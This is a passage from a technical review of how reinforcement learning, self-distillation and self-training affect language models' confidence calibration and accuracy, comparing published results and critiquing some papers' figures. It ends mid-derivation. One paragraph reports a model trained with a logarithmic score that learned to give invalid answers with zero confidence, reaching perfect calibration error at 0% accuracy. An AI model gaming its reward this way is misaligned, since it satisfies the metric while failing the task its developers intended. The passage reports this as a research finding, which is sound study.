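The abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence reliability is too strong. ECE improved under both, and AUROC fell only under DPO. GRPO's ECE fell by 0.028 while its accuracy rose by 2.4 points, so the extra right answers explain most of the improvement. Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO in the model's final training stage, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can repair a model after reinforcement learning, but it can't show how much damage the earlier stage did.

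The trivia results show what GRPO did to the confidence figures. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and split them into ten equal groups. The middle groups differ most:

| Group | Fine-tuning: confidence | Fine-tuning: accuracy | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.228 | 15.2% | 0.000 | 16.7% |
| 4th | 0.312 | 23.3% | 0.000 | 30.2% |
| 5th | 0.457 | 44.0% | 0.011 | 44.4% |
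| 6th | 0.644 | 63.8% | 0.959 | 66.6% |
| 7th | 0.784 | 81.3% | 1.000 | 79.5% |

After GRPO, the model assigns a probability near 0 that an answer is right when accuracy is below about 50%, and a probability near 1 when accuracy is higher. The reward was 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No", so a model that outputs "Yes" with probability $s$ for an answer with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $ps+(1-p)(1-s)$. This average is highest at $s=1$ when $p$ is above one half and at $s=0$ when $p$ is below it. GRPO therefore trained the model toward certainty in both directions, which left it with too little confidence in answers that were right 30% or 44% of the time.

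The practical difference is large. Xie and colleagues let each model look up documents only if its confidence fell below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's share of lookups only from 25% to 31%, but increased the fine-tuned model's share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

They recommend this kind of fine-tuning as a repair after reinforcement learning, and call it self-distillation, though it is simpler than the token-by-token matching described earlier. The model writes its own solutions, then learns through ordinary fine-tuning to imitate one that is correct according to an answer key. This keeps the model close to its usual way of reasoning. Fine-tuning on the human-written GSM8K solutions cut GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. For the confidence question, the training data also included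 wrong solutions, labelled "No".

All seven test tasks were also training tasks. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested each model on a related dataset as well as its training dataset. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions, either about common sense or about whether a prompt is safe. On the related datasets, average ECE fell from 0.156 to 0.068 with fine-tuning and to 0.115 with GRPO. GRPO was more accurate, at 87.9% compared with 85.0% for fine-tuning.

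Across all their tests, accuracy plus ECE, which approximates an overconfident model's average confidence, was about 99% for GRPO and 98% for the untrained models. Training had hardly changed confidence, and ECE fell because the models made fewer errors. Yaldiz and colleagues traced this to the reasoning that comes before the answer. In 64 rollouts per question from the untrained models, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no less confident answers to reinforce. When they swapped in reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, again with near-certainty.

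This effect of reasoning also weakens the comparison between the fine-tuned and GRPO models. The fine-tuned models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so part of the gap in ECE comes from whether the model reasoned before its confidence was measured.

### Certainty on new questions

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers a theoretical reason for overconfidence under correct labels. It states that without a term to preserve variety, every optimal solution to an accuracy-only objective puts all the probability on a single correct response. The proof in its appendix supports only the weaker claim that an optimal solution puts no probability on wrong responses. A model could spread its probability over a hundred correct responses and still earn the full reward.

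The overconfidence must come from questions the model gets wrong, because being certain of a right answer is not a calibration error. The paper argues that training a model to near-certainty on one question also makes it nearly certain on similar questions, even though their answers may differ.

Results from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fit this argument. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with correct labels on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The trained model claimed near-certainty on almost everything. Part of the rise in ECE may be due to prompting, since the original and trained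 models had different instructions for stating their confidence.

The evidence in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* is less clear. Across five sets of mathematics problems, GRPO with correct labels raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 46.4% to 57.4% and reduced the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. For confidence based on token probabilities, the paper reports that ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, while a measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the printed formula, this measure is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, so the reported values must come from a different calculation.

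### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes a confidence $c$ after its answer. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2,$$

which is correctness minus the Brier score. A confident right answer earns 1 and a confident wrong one −1. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

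$$\mathbb E[R]=p-\big[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\big]=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The second term disappears only when $c=p$, so the best confidence to state is the actual probability of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The first term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the answer $108 has a 62.5% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence scores 0.25 on average, while claiming 62.5% scores 0.39.

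Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so it had 0% accuracy and a perfect ECE. The model trained with the Brier score gave valid guesses and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic version didn't collapse on HotpotQA, but it was slightly less accurate.

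On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning but still high.

A reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model sometimes writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models start out using a few high values and keep using them through reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the models beforehand to use a wider range, which reduced calibration error with five algorithms.

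### How GRPO can spoil a proper reward

Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied inherently random outcomes, such as the results of biology experiments. Reasoning can't make predictions of these outcomes certain, so the model should output a probability.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the rollouts in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. Under the Brier score, the 90% prediction does better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't. On average it loses by 0.04, so training should favour 70%. But dividing by the spread of the group's scores gives the better prediction an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. The 90% prediction now gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in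 30%, an average of +0.4, so training favours it.

In a simulation with 20 categories of event, Bereket and Leskovec rewarded predictions with the logarithmic score. The model trained with GRPO learned to predict 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with ordinary GRPO and 0.036 without the division, with nearly identical accuracy. RLOO and PPO, an older algorithm that learns a separate estimate of the expected reward, also produced well-calibrated models. Bereket and Leskovec deliberately kept a late GRPO checkpoint, after its validation reward had begun to fall, so stopping earlier would probably have harmed calibration less.

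Damani and colleagues removed the division from RLCR. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the division was harmful in another setting. Its method, RLEC, lets a user set a target for minimum accuracy, and the model declines questions on which it expects to fall short. With the division, the model declined about equally often whatever the target. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a 10% target and 49% at a 90% target.

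### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Whether RLCR costs accuracy is in dispute. These are the published comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning on correct labels:

| Tested by | Model | Test | Ordinary | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Eight benchmarks | 58.2% | 57.4% |
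| He and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Eight benchmarks | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | Code | 51.4% | 48.2% |

Part of the 8-billion-parameter model's 3.9-point loss on mathematics comes from the answer format. The ordinary model scores 60.4% when it only has to answer and 57.4% when it must also state its confidence, as the RLCR model does. When both models state their confidence, RLCR scores higher on three of the five test sets and lower on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. The losses on code and in the larger model are harder to explain this way.

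The reward itself may explain why performance drops on hard problems. For a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, so an extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.2 points of reward when $p$ is 10% and 1.8 points when $p$ is 90%. An ordinary correctness reward rises by the same amount in both cases. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes a related weakness: when the stated confidence is zero, right and wrong answers both earn a reward of zero, which is the lowest possible for a right answer and the highest possible for a wrong one. It tests giving the Brier term a third of its weight to restore a gap. Results for the smaller model that He and colleagues tested also fit this explanation, since RLCR scored 4.6 points lower on AIME but 4.2 points higher on the easier MATH problems.

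*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes the overconfidence to a conflict between gradients. If right answers come with higher confidence than wrong ones, making right answers more likely also raises the average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence, so the two updates conflict.

However, the proof leaves out a term. It holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, although the other update is raising accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with a stated confidence of 95% in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points above its accuracy. If accuracy rises to 70% and those two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 92%, but the gap shrinks to 22 points. Higher accuracy therefore improves calibration here, even though average confidence moves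 in the wrong direction.

A more practical conflict arises because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Under RLCR, an answer given with 10% confidence receives a reward of 0.19 if it is right and −0.01 if it is wrong. Good reasoning therefore gets little credit when the model states low confidence after it.

The paper's method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), addresses this by scoring the answer and the stated confidence separately. Correctness determines the advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens only. The reward for the confidence tokens depends on how close the stated confidence is to a target halfway between the group's accuracy and the rollout's own correctness (1 or 0). If five of eight rollouts are right, the target is 0.8125 for the right ones and 0.3125 for the wrong ones.

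On the five mathematics sets, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so its main advantage is accuracy. Removing the separation lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. However, DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance to the target. In this example, a model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would earn the most reward by always writing 0.8125, which is 19 points too high.

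### Why pseudo-labels lose the benefit

Correct labels help reinforcement learning most on questions where the majority is wrong but a few rollouts are right. This fits the paired runs by Wilson and colleagues, in which training on majority votes increased the amount by which vote share exceeded accuracy, while training on correct labels hardly changed it. However, if all the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, even correct labels don't reduce the model's confidence, because every rollout gets zero reward.

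For fine-tuning, the benefit depends entirely on the labels being correct, because maximum likelihood reproduces the frequencies in the training data. In the 60/40 example, correct labels differ from the model's most likely answer, A, on 40% of the questions, so the model learns to be 60% confident in A. Pseudo-labels differ from A only when another answer wins the vote by chance. With 64 rollouts, A wins about 95% of the time, so the model learns to give A with 95% probability. A is still right on only 60% of the questions, and the ECE rises from zero to 0.35.

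Training on all the model's rollouts, without a vote, would keep the probability of A at 60%, but it would not change accuracy. The vote raises accuracy by discarding minority answers, which reflected the model's uncertainty.

The "Yes" and "No" training used by Xie and colleagues also depends on correct labels. If the majority answer decides which solutions count as correct, the model learns to predict whether a solution matches the majority answer, and a unanimous wrong answer gets the label "Yes".

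LMSI, which fine-tunes on majority answers, does not appear to improve calibration as correct labels do. When Chen and Li used it to train a model on materials science, the model became slightly worse calibrated on that subject. Xie and colleagues cut the ECE of a related model of the same size by about four fifths by fine-tuning on correct labels, although they measured confidence by token probabilities, whereas Chen and Li used vote share.

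## Why does accuracy fall outside the training domain?

In Chen and Li's comparison, LMSI lost about five points of accuracy out of domain, while TTRL and N-OPSD lost nothing on average. LMSI most likely lost accuracy through forgetting, because training on a fixed set of texts tends to move a model further from its old behaviour than training on fresh rollouts does. Researchers have also found that self-distillation can make models express less doubt and use fewer ways of solving a problem, but the evidence that these changes lower accuracy is mixed. Nearly all of that evidence comes from experiments in which the teacher saw correct solutions, so it may not apply to label-free training.

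### Forgetting when the training text is fixed

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested a method very close to LMSI. They sampled answers from four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned each model on its own answers for two epochs (passes through the data). The main difference from LMSI is that they selected answers by correctness, not by a vote. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested them on the other tasks, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety questions. For a similar gain on the training task, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on these tests clearly more than GRPO did. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with more epochs.

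GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model explains little of the difference, because GRPO did about as well without it in most of the tests. Fine-tuning caused substantially less forgetting when the model wrote new answers to train on at the start of each epoch.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the best predictor of forgetting, regardless of training method, was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on questions from the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and 96% in a small image network.

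The image network shows why fixed targets can move a model so far. Its task is to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so every even digit is a correct label for an image of a 4. In an invented example, the network initially answers 4 half the time, 8 30% of the time and an odd digit 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards 4 and 8 equally, so it can reach 99% accuracy by raising their probabilities in proportion, to about 62% and 37%. The divergence from the original network is then 0.43. If the fixed label is always 8, the network might end at 98% for 8 and 1% for 4. Accuracy is the same, but the divergence is 2.20. When *RL's Razor* instead used fixed labels as close as possible to the network's original answers, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

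By this reasoning LMSI should be fairly safe, because the model writes its own training texts and keeping only the majority rollouts doesn't favour one wording over another. But the training set is a small sample of the solutions the model could write, and a model that memorises those texts has moved far from its original behaviour. Nobody seems to have measured this for LMSI, although it would explain why rewriting the answers each epoch helps.

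Training on fresh rollouts doesn't guarantee less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* simulates old knowledge and a new task as bell curves. When the model was a single curve, it lost 70% of the old knowledge after training on fresh samples and 64% after training on fixed data. When the model had two curves, training on fresh samples left the old knowledge largely intact, while training on fixed data lost 12% of it. A language model is probably closer to the second case, since it can already do many different things.

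TTRL fits this account because it uses fresh rollouts and kept its accuracy where LMSI lost it. Intuitor, which also uses fresh rollouts, fits less well because three of its copies lost nine or ten points on Edu-Feedback. Fresh rollouts limit how abruptly a model changes, but they don't ensure that the reward improves it.

Self-distillation is harder to classify because it trains on fresh rollouts but corrects every token. Robert and Qader suggest that it forgets less than fine-tuning and more than reinforcement learning. They cite a study in which self-distilled models forgot more than GRPO-trained models after learning several tasks in sequence. However, they note that Hübotter and colleagues found the opposite after training on a single task, and that the disagreement is unresolved.

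### Fewer expressions of doubt

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" in the middle of a solution. A model can't erase what it has written, and each new token depends on the text before it, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the answer. After "wait", the model is more likely to recheck the last step or try another method. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-distillation harms mathematical reasoning by suppressing such phrases.

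One example is a competition problem about filling a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. Read as numbers, the two rows must add up to 999 and the three columns to 99. A self-distilled model correctly worked out that the top row's digits add up to 8 and that each column's digits add up to 9. It then left out the condition on the top row, counted ten possibilities for each column, and answered 1,000. It checked its answer only against the sample grid in the question, which satisfies every condition. A grid with zeros on top and nines below would have exposed the error, because its columns add up to 27. A copy of the same model trained with GRPO rechecked its conditions repeatedly and gave the right answer, 45.

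To see how the teacher context affects doubt, Kim and colleagues took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model usually got wrong. They gave the model different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column shows their word counts divided by the length of the answers.

| What the model sees besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
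|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its thinking section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model could see the full solution, the number of doubt words it used fell by a factor of about 21. This was mostly because its answers were seven times shorter, but it also used doubt words only a third as often per token.

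When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 of these confident answers, all correct and written by the model with the solution in view, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they used 800 correct answers that it had written without seeing the solution, accuracy fell only to 51.0%. Training on correct answers can therefore make a model's reasoning much worse. But the answers written with the solution in view were about 2,000 tokens long and the others about 12,000, so the comparison can't show whether accuracy fell because the shorter answers expressed less doubt or because they included less reasoning.

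The next experiment compared SDPO with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. SDPO's teacher was given a correct solution. With SDPO, accuracy on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set, fell by 40.7% for the DeepSeek model, 12.1% for Qwen3-8B with long reasoning and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. (These appear to be percentages of the starting score, not percentage points.) GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the thinking section from the solution given to SDPO's teacher made the drop smaller. Slowly updating the teacher to follow the student made it larger, probably because the teacher then expressed less doubt as the student did.

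A more direct test penalised the ten doubt words during GRPO, even in correct rollouts. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing the words causes some of the harm, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the test can't separate the effect of suppressing the words from the effect of length. More doubt isn't always better, since GRPO reduced the number of doubt words in Qwen3-8B with long reasoning while its accuracy held steady.

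The damage also depends on how varied the training questions are. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning off, on between 1 and 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even in training. On unseen problems, SDPO did the most harm with the smallest training sets, while GRPO improved as the set grew. This may explain why self-distillation looks so good on chemistry, where the 2,400 questions cover only six main types and the test questions come from the same pool.

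He and colleagues found the opposite for majority voting, where small training sets prevented collapse, perhaps because TTRL stops training on a question once the vote is unanimous. A self-distillation teacher, by contrast, can keep changing the wording of an answer that is already right.

A model can voice doubt and still be poorly calibrated. It can write "wait" a hundred times and reach the same wrong answer in all eight rollouts, or never write it and split its votes in proportion to its accuracy. Kim and colleagues measured token entropy but not ECE. Under SDPO, entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248 in the DeepSeek model but barely changed in Qwen3-8B with long reasoning off (0.100 to 0.099), even though that model's AIME accuracy fell from 25% to 23%.

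### Does the teacher's solution do the damage?

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase et al., 2026) tested whether the teacher needs the solution to the student's problem by replacing it with a worked solution to a different mathematics problem. On three sets of competition problems, the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 20.4% to 31.1% when the teacher had the matching solution and to 41.4% when it had the unrelated one. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 18.7% to 23.1% and 26.1%, respectively. A teacher's influence therefore comes partly from the style and format of its context.

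Some contexts are much worse than others. Worked physics problems reduced accuracy on algebra and caused endless repetition. When the teacher for the 4-billion-parameter model was given only the problem, with no worked solution, accuracy fell to about 1%, so self-distillation can evidently fail badly without any leaked answer. The other-problem method is the labelled method most similar to Chen and Li's N-OPSD, which gives the teacher solved examples from the same domain. This similarity makes N-OPSD's harmless results less surprising, although Ichihara and colleagues tested their trained models only on mathematics.

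The results from Ichihara and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the losses under SDPO. With long reasoning off and matching solutions, the same Qwen3-8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0%, whereas Kim and colleagues saw a small fall. The training recipes differ considerably. Ichihara and colleagues followed the original OPSD set-up, which by default trains on only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer, uses smaller batches and makes smaller changes to the weights. Kim and colleagues tried that set-up on Qwen3-1.7B and saw accuracy rise early and then decline, so the result can depend on when training stops.

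The effect also depends on the starting model. Robert and Qader cite experiments in which showing the teacher extra information harmed models trained for long reasoning by up to 17% in relative terms, but helped instruction-tuned ones. A model that expresses little doubt before this training loses less from it.

### Fewer ways to reach the right answer

A model can also lose accuracy on new problems because it has come to rely on one method. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) argues that self-distillation encourages this reliance even when every solution given to the teacher is correct.

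Suppose a model has two correct ways to work out the restaurant bill. It usually adds the tip to the total, and a third as often it adds 20% to each dish. Reinforcement learning with correct labels gives both the same reward, so at its ideal solution the ratio remains 3 to 1. In self-distillation, the teacher sees a correct rollout $d$ and tends to favour answers that resemble it. If solution $y_1$ starts out $k$ times as likely as $y_2$, and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$, the ideal ratio after training is

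$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb E_d\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x,d)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_2\mid x,d)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The bracket compares how much the demonstration helps each solution. If seeing one method doubles its probability and halves the other's, and the demonstrations also come in a ratio of 3 to 1, the exponential equals 2 when there is no drift penalty, so the ratio between the solutions widens to 6 to 1. If the updated model then supplies both the teacher and the demonstrations, the next round widens the ratio to about 16 to 1, although the derivation itself assumes a fixed teacher.

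To measure the effect, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. In each graph, several chains of named things, such as birds or fruits, lead out from a central point, and more than one chain reaches a target. Some successful paths in training had 11 points and others had 15, so a model could do well by learning only the short ones. The researchers then made a harder test by breaking links in the chains that led to one of the two targets. The self-distilled model did well on ordinary graphs but failed completely on the harder ones. Across 64 rollouts per graph, its paths also passed through fewer kinds of things than those of the GRPO models.

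They also reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts is right. If it hardly rises with $k$, extra attempts seldom solve anything new. These are averages over four science subjects:

| Model | Training | One rollout | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

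The self-distilled models were more accurate with one rollout but gained less from another 15. This is weaker evidence than the graphs because the science questions are multiple choice. Random guessing among four options would almost certainly find the right one within 16 tries, so a high pass@16 can come from scattered guesses as well as varied reasoning. The table also includes no untrained models, so it can't show whether the models lost solutions during self-distillation.

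Accuracy mostly didn't fall in the competition results of Ichihara and colleagues. With matching solutions, the average chance of at least one right answer in 12 attempts rose from 41.9% to 57.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 40.0% to 48.3% for the 4-billion one, but fell slightly, from 66.4% to 64.7%, for the 1.7-billion one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had also found that SDFT kept its advantage at up to 128 rollouts.

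The proposed cause, that common solutions appear more often as demonstrations, is also incomplete. If it were the only cause, more varied demonstrations should help, but when Nicolicioiu and colleagues used correct, varied solutions from other models on the graphs, the students' paths remained just as uniform. The teacher's own preferences or the reverse KL loss may matter more.

The bias could be stronger in label-free training, because U-OPSD's teacher is given a majority solution instead of a checked one. But U-OPSD does not correct rollouts that reach the majority answer, however unusual their method, which could weaken the bias. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

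### Why did Intuitor improve at code?

Intuitor, which used no labels, provides the clearest contrary evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B only on mathematics and tested it on LiveCodeBench, where a model writes programs, and CRUXEval, where it predicts a program's output.

| Training on mathematics | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 23.6% | 37.7% |
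| GRPO, correct labels | 8.5% | 34.1% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, majority votes | 8.6% | 29.9% | 39.8% |
| Intuitor | 15.3% | 41.6% | 37.9% |
| Intuitor, no drift penalty | 8.1% | 39.0% | 35.9% |

Much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a usable form. On one example programming problem, the model returned an empty code template before training and again after 10 and 20 steps. At step 30 it wrote a program that didn't work, and at step 40 it wrote one that did. It had also started to reason in words before writing code, a habit that mathematics training can teach without teaching any programming.

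Results for other models fit this reading. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.6% to 19.0% with Intuitor, and to 20.0% with GRPO using correct labels. Qwen3-14B went from 35.8% to 35.6%. OLMo-2 gained half a point on LiveCodeBench and lost two points on CRUXEval. Chen and Li's starting model had already learned to reason at length, so it had less room for this kind of improvement.

The drift penalty also matters. Without it, the gain in programming disappeared and the MMLU-Pro score fell by almost two points. Mathematics scores hardly changed, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the difference. Chen and Li set this penalty to zero for TTRL, and if they did the same for Intuitor, that could explain part of its losses.

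The experiments differ in most of the things that could affect transfer:

| Study | Starting model | Training | Test | Change | Correct solutions used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Reasoning models | Mathematics, 100 steps of 256 questions | Unseen competition problems | Down 12% to 46% | Yes, shown to the teacher |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Qwen3, long reasoning off in the student | Mathematics | Unseen competition problems | Up | Yes, from the same or another problem |
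| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B base | Mathematics, 58 steps of 128 questions | Writing programs | Up 6 points | No |
| Chen and Li, Intuitor | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | A single domain | Other domains | Down 1.2 points on average | No |

These results can all be true. A base model that often fails to produce an answer can gain a lot from a short training run on almost any subject, while a reasoning model can lose habits it needs for hard problems. Training length probably adds to the difference. *No Free Lunch* found that the self-certainty reward improved performance in mathematics for 20 steps and then made it worse, though Intuitor's drift penalty may have delayed such a decline.

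The explanation is weakest for Chen and Li's label-free losses. Their published results include neither counts of doubt words nor pass@k, so they can't show whether Intuitor failed on Edu-Feedback because the model expressed less doubt, because its answers became less varied, or for another reason, such as a changed answer format.

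## What happens to confidence over repeated rounds?

When a model trains for several rounds on its own answers, its confidence tends to rise while its accuracy barely changes. In the most careful measurement so far, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's confidence was about five points too high after five rounds. The rise came mostly from training twice on each answer and partly from cutting off unlikely words during sampling, so self-training doesn't have to cause it. But majority voting raises confidence even when the loop avoids both practices.

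### Revising answers round by round

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked calibration over rounds in two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The questions came from all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In each round, the model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, and answered again with the feedback in view. In most runs the weights never changed. In some runs the model first wrote out its reasoning, in up to 128 or 512 tokens. In others, the researchers had fine-tuned it on an existing dataset of self-corrections.

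The paper reports that ECE rose steadily over the rounds, and that the most confident answers were right less often by the fifth round than in the first. The trend was less uniform than the abstract suggests. ECE tended to be lower when the model wrote out its reasoning, and fine-tuning lowered it for Llama but raised it for the DeepSeek model.

The ECE levels are also suspiciously high. Llama's worst ECE stayed below 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. For an overconfident model, an ECE of 0.7 means at most 30% accuracy, and guessing among four options gets 25%. If the figures were near 0.7, the models were barely beating chance, and low accuracy would explain much of the calibration error.

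Huang, Li and colleagues also compared recalibrating once before the first round, once after the last round, and during every round. They used a form of temperature scaling in which a small network predicts the temperature. In the abstract they recommend recalibrating every round, but in the introduction, the discussion of the results and the conclusion they favour waiting until the end. They plot these results without tabulating them. By their description of the plots, recalibrating after the last round gave a markedly lower ECE than either alternative, and for Llama, recalibrating first or in every round gave a higher ECE than not recalibrating at all. A likely reason is that each revision shifts the model's confidence, so an earlier correction no longer fits.

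The same timing wasn't best for accuracy. The DeepSeek model's accuracy improved steadily when recalibration came first. Llama's was highest with recalibration in every round, although it still declined. Ordinary temperature scaling doesn't change the chosen answer, so any accuracy gain must come from its effect on later rounds.

### Five rounds of training

Sumit and colleagues changed the weights in every round, so their loop is a better guide to self-training. They had Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning off, give one short answer to each of 3,000 factual questions, then fine-tuned it for two epochs on those answers without voting or checking whether they were correct. The new model then answered the same questions to supply the next round's training data. They ran the five-round loop with three random seeds and tested each model on 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the training pool.

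Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 56.7%, and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. Average confidence changed more, ending 4.9 points above accuracy when measured with the temperature that had calibrated the starting model. The gap was nearly the same across the three seeds.

Raw ECE barely reflected this, rising by only 0.015 from 0.391, because the starting model's uncorrected confidence was already 96.3%. Suppose a question has two options and training widens the gap between the model's internal scores for them from 20 to 24. The probability of the favoured option rounds to 100% both before and after, so the change doesn't show up in raw ECE. At the calibrating temperature of about 10.5, the same change raises confidence from 87% to 91%.

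The top of the ranking also got worse, although AUROC hardly moved. On the 120 questions (a fifth of the total) where each model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% for the starting model to 80.0% for the trained models, or from 16 wrong answers to about 24. Average precision, a ranking measure that gives most weight to the surest answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, more than chance would explain in each of the three seeds. Someone who accepts only a model's surest answers would notice this decline more than the average drift.

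Sumit and colleagues conclude that self-training mainly shifts the model's temperature. The drift supports this, but the corrected ECE figures add little evidence. ECE was 0.074 at the start and 0.090 after five rounds with the old temperature, and refitting the temperature on labels reduced it only to 0.089. Much of all three figures is probably due to chance. With 300 questions sorted into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06, because accuracy in such small bins varies by chance. Some of the remaining rise may also come from the extra errors among the most confident answers, which changing the temperature generally can't fix.

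### Why self-training need not sharpen

Fine-tuning on an answer $y$ moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises $\log p_\theta(y)$. If the answers are exact samples from the model itself, the average direction is

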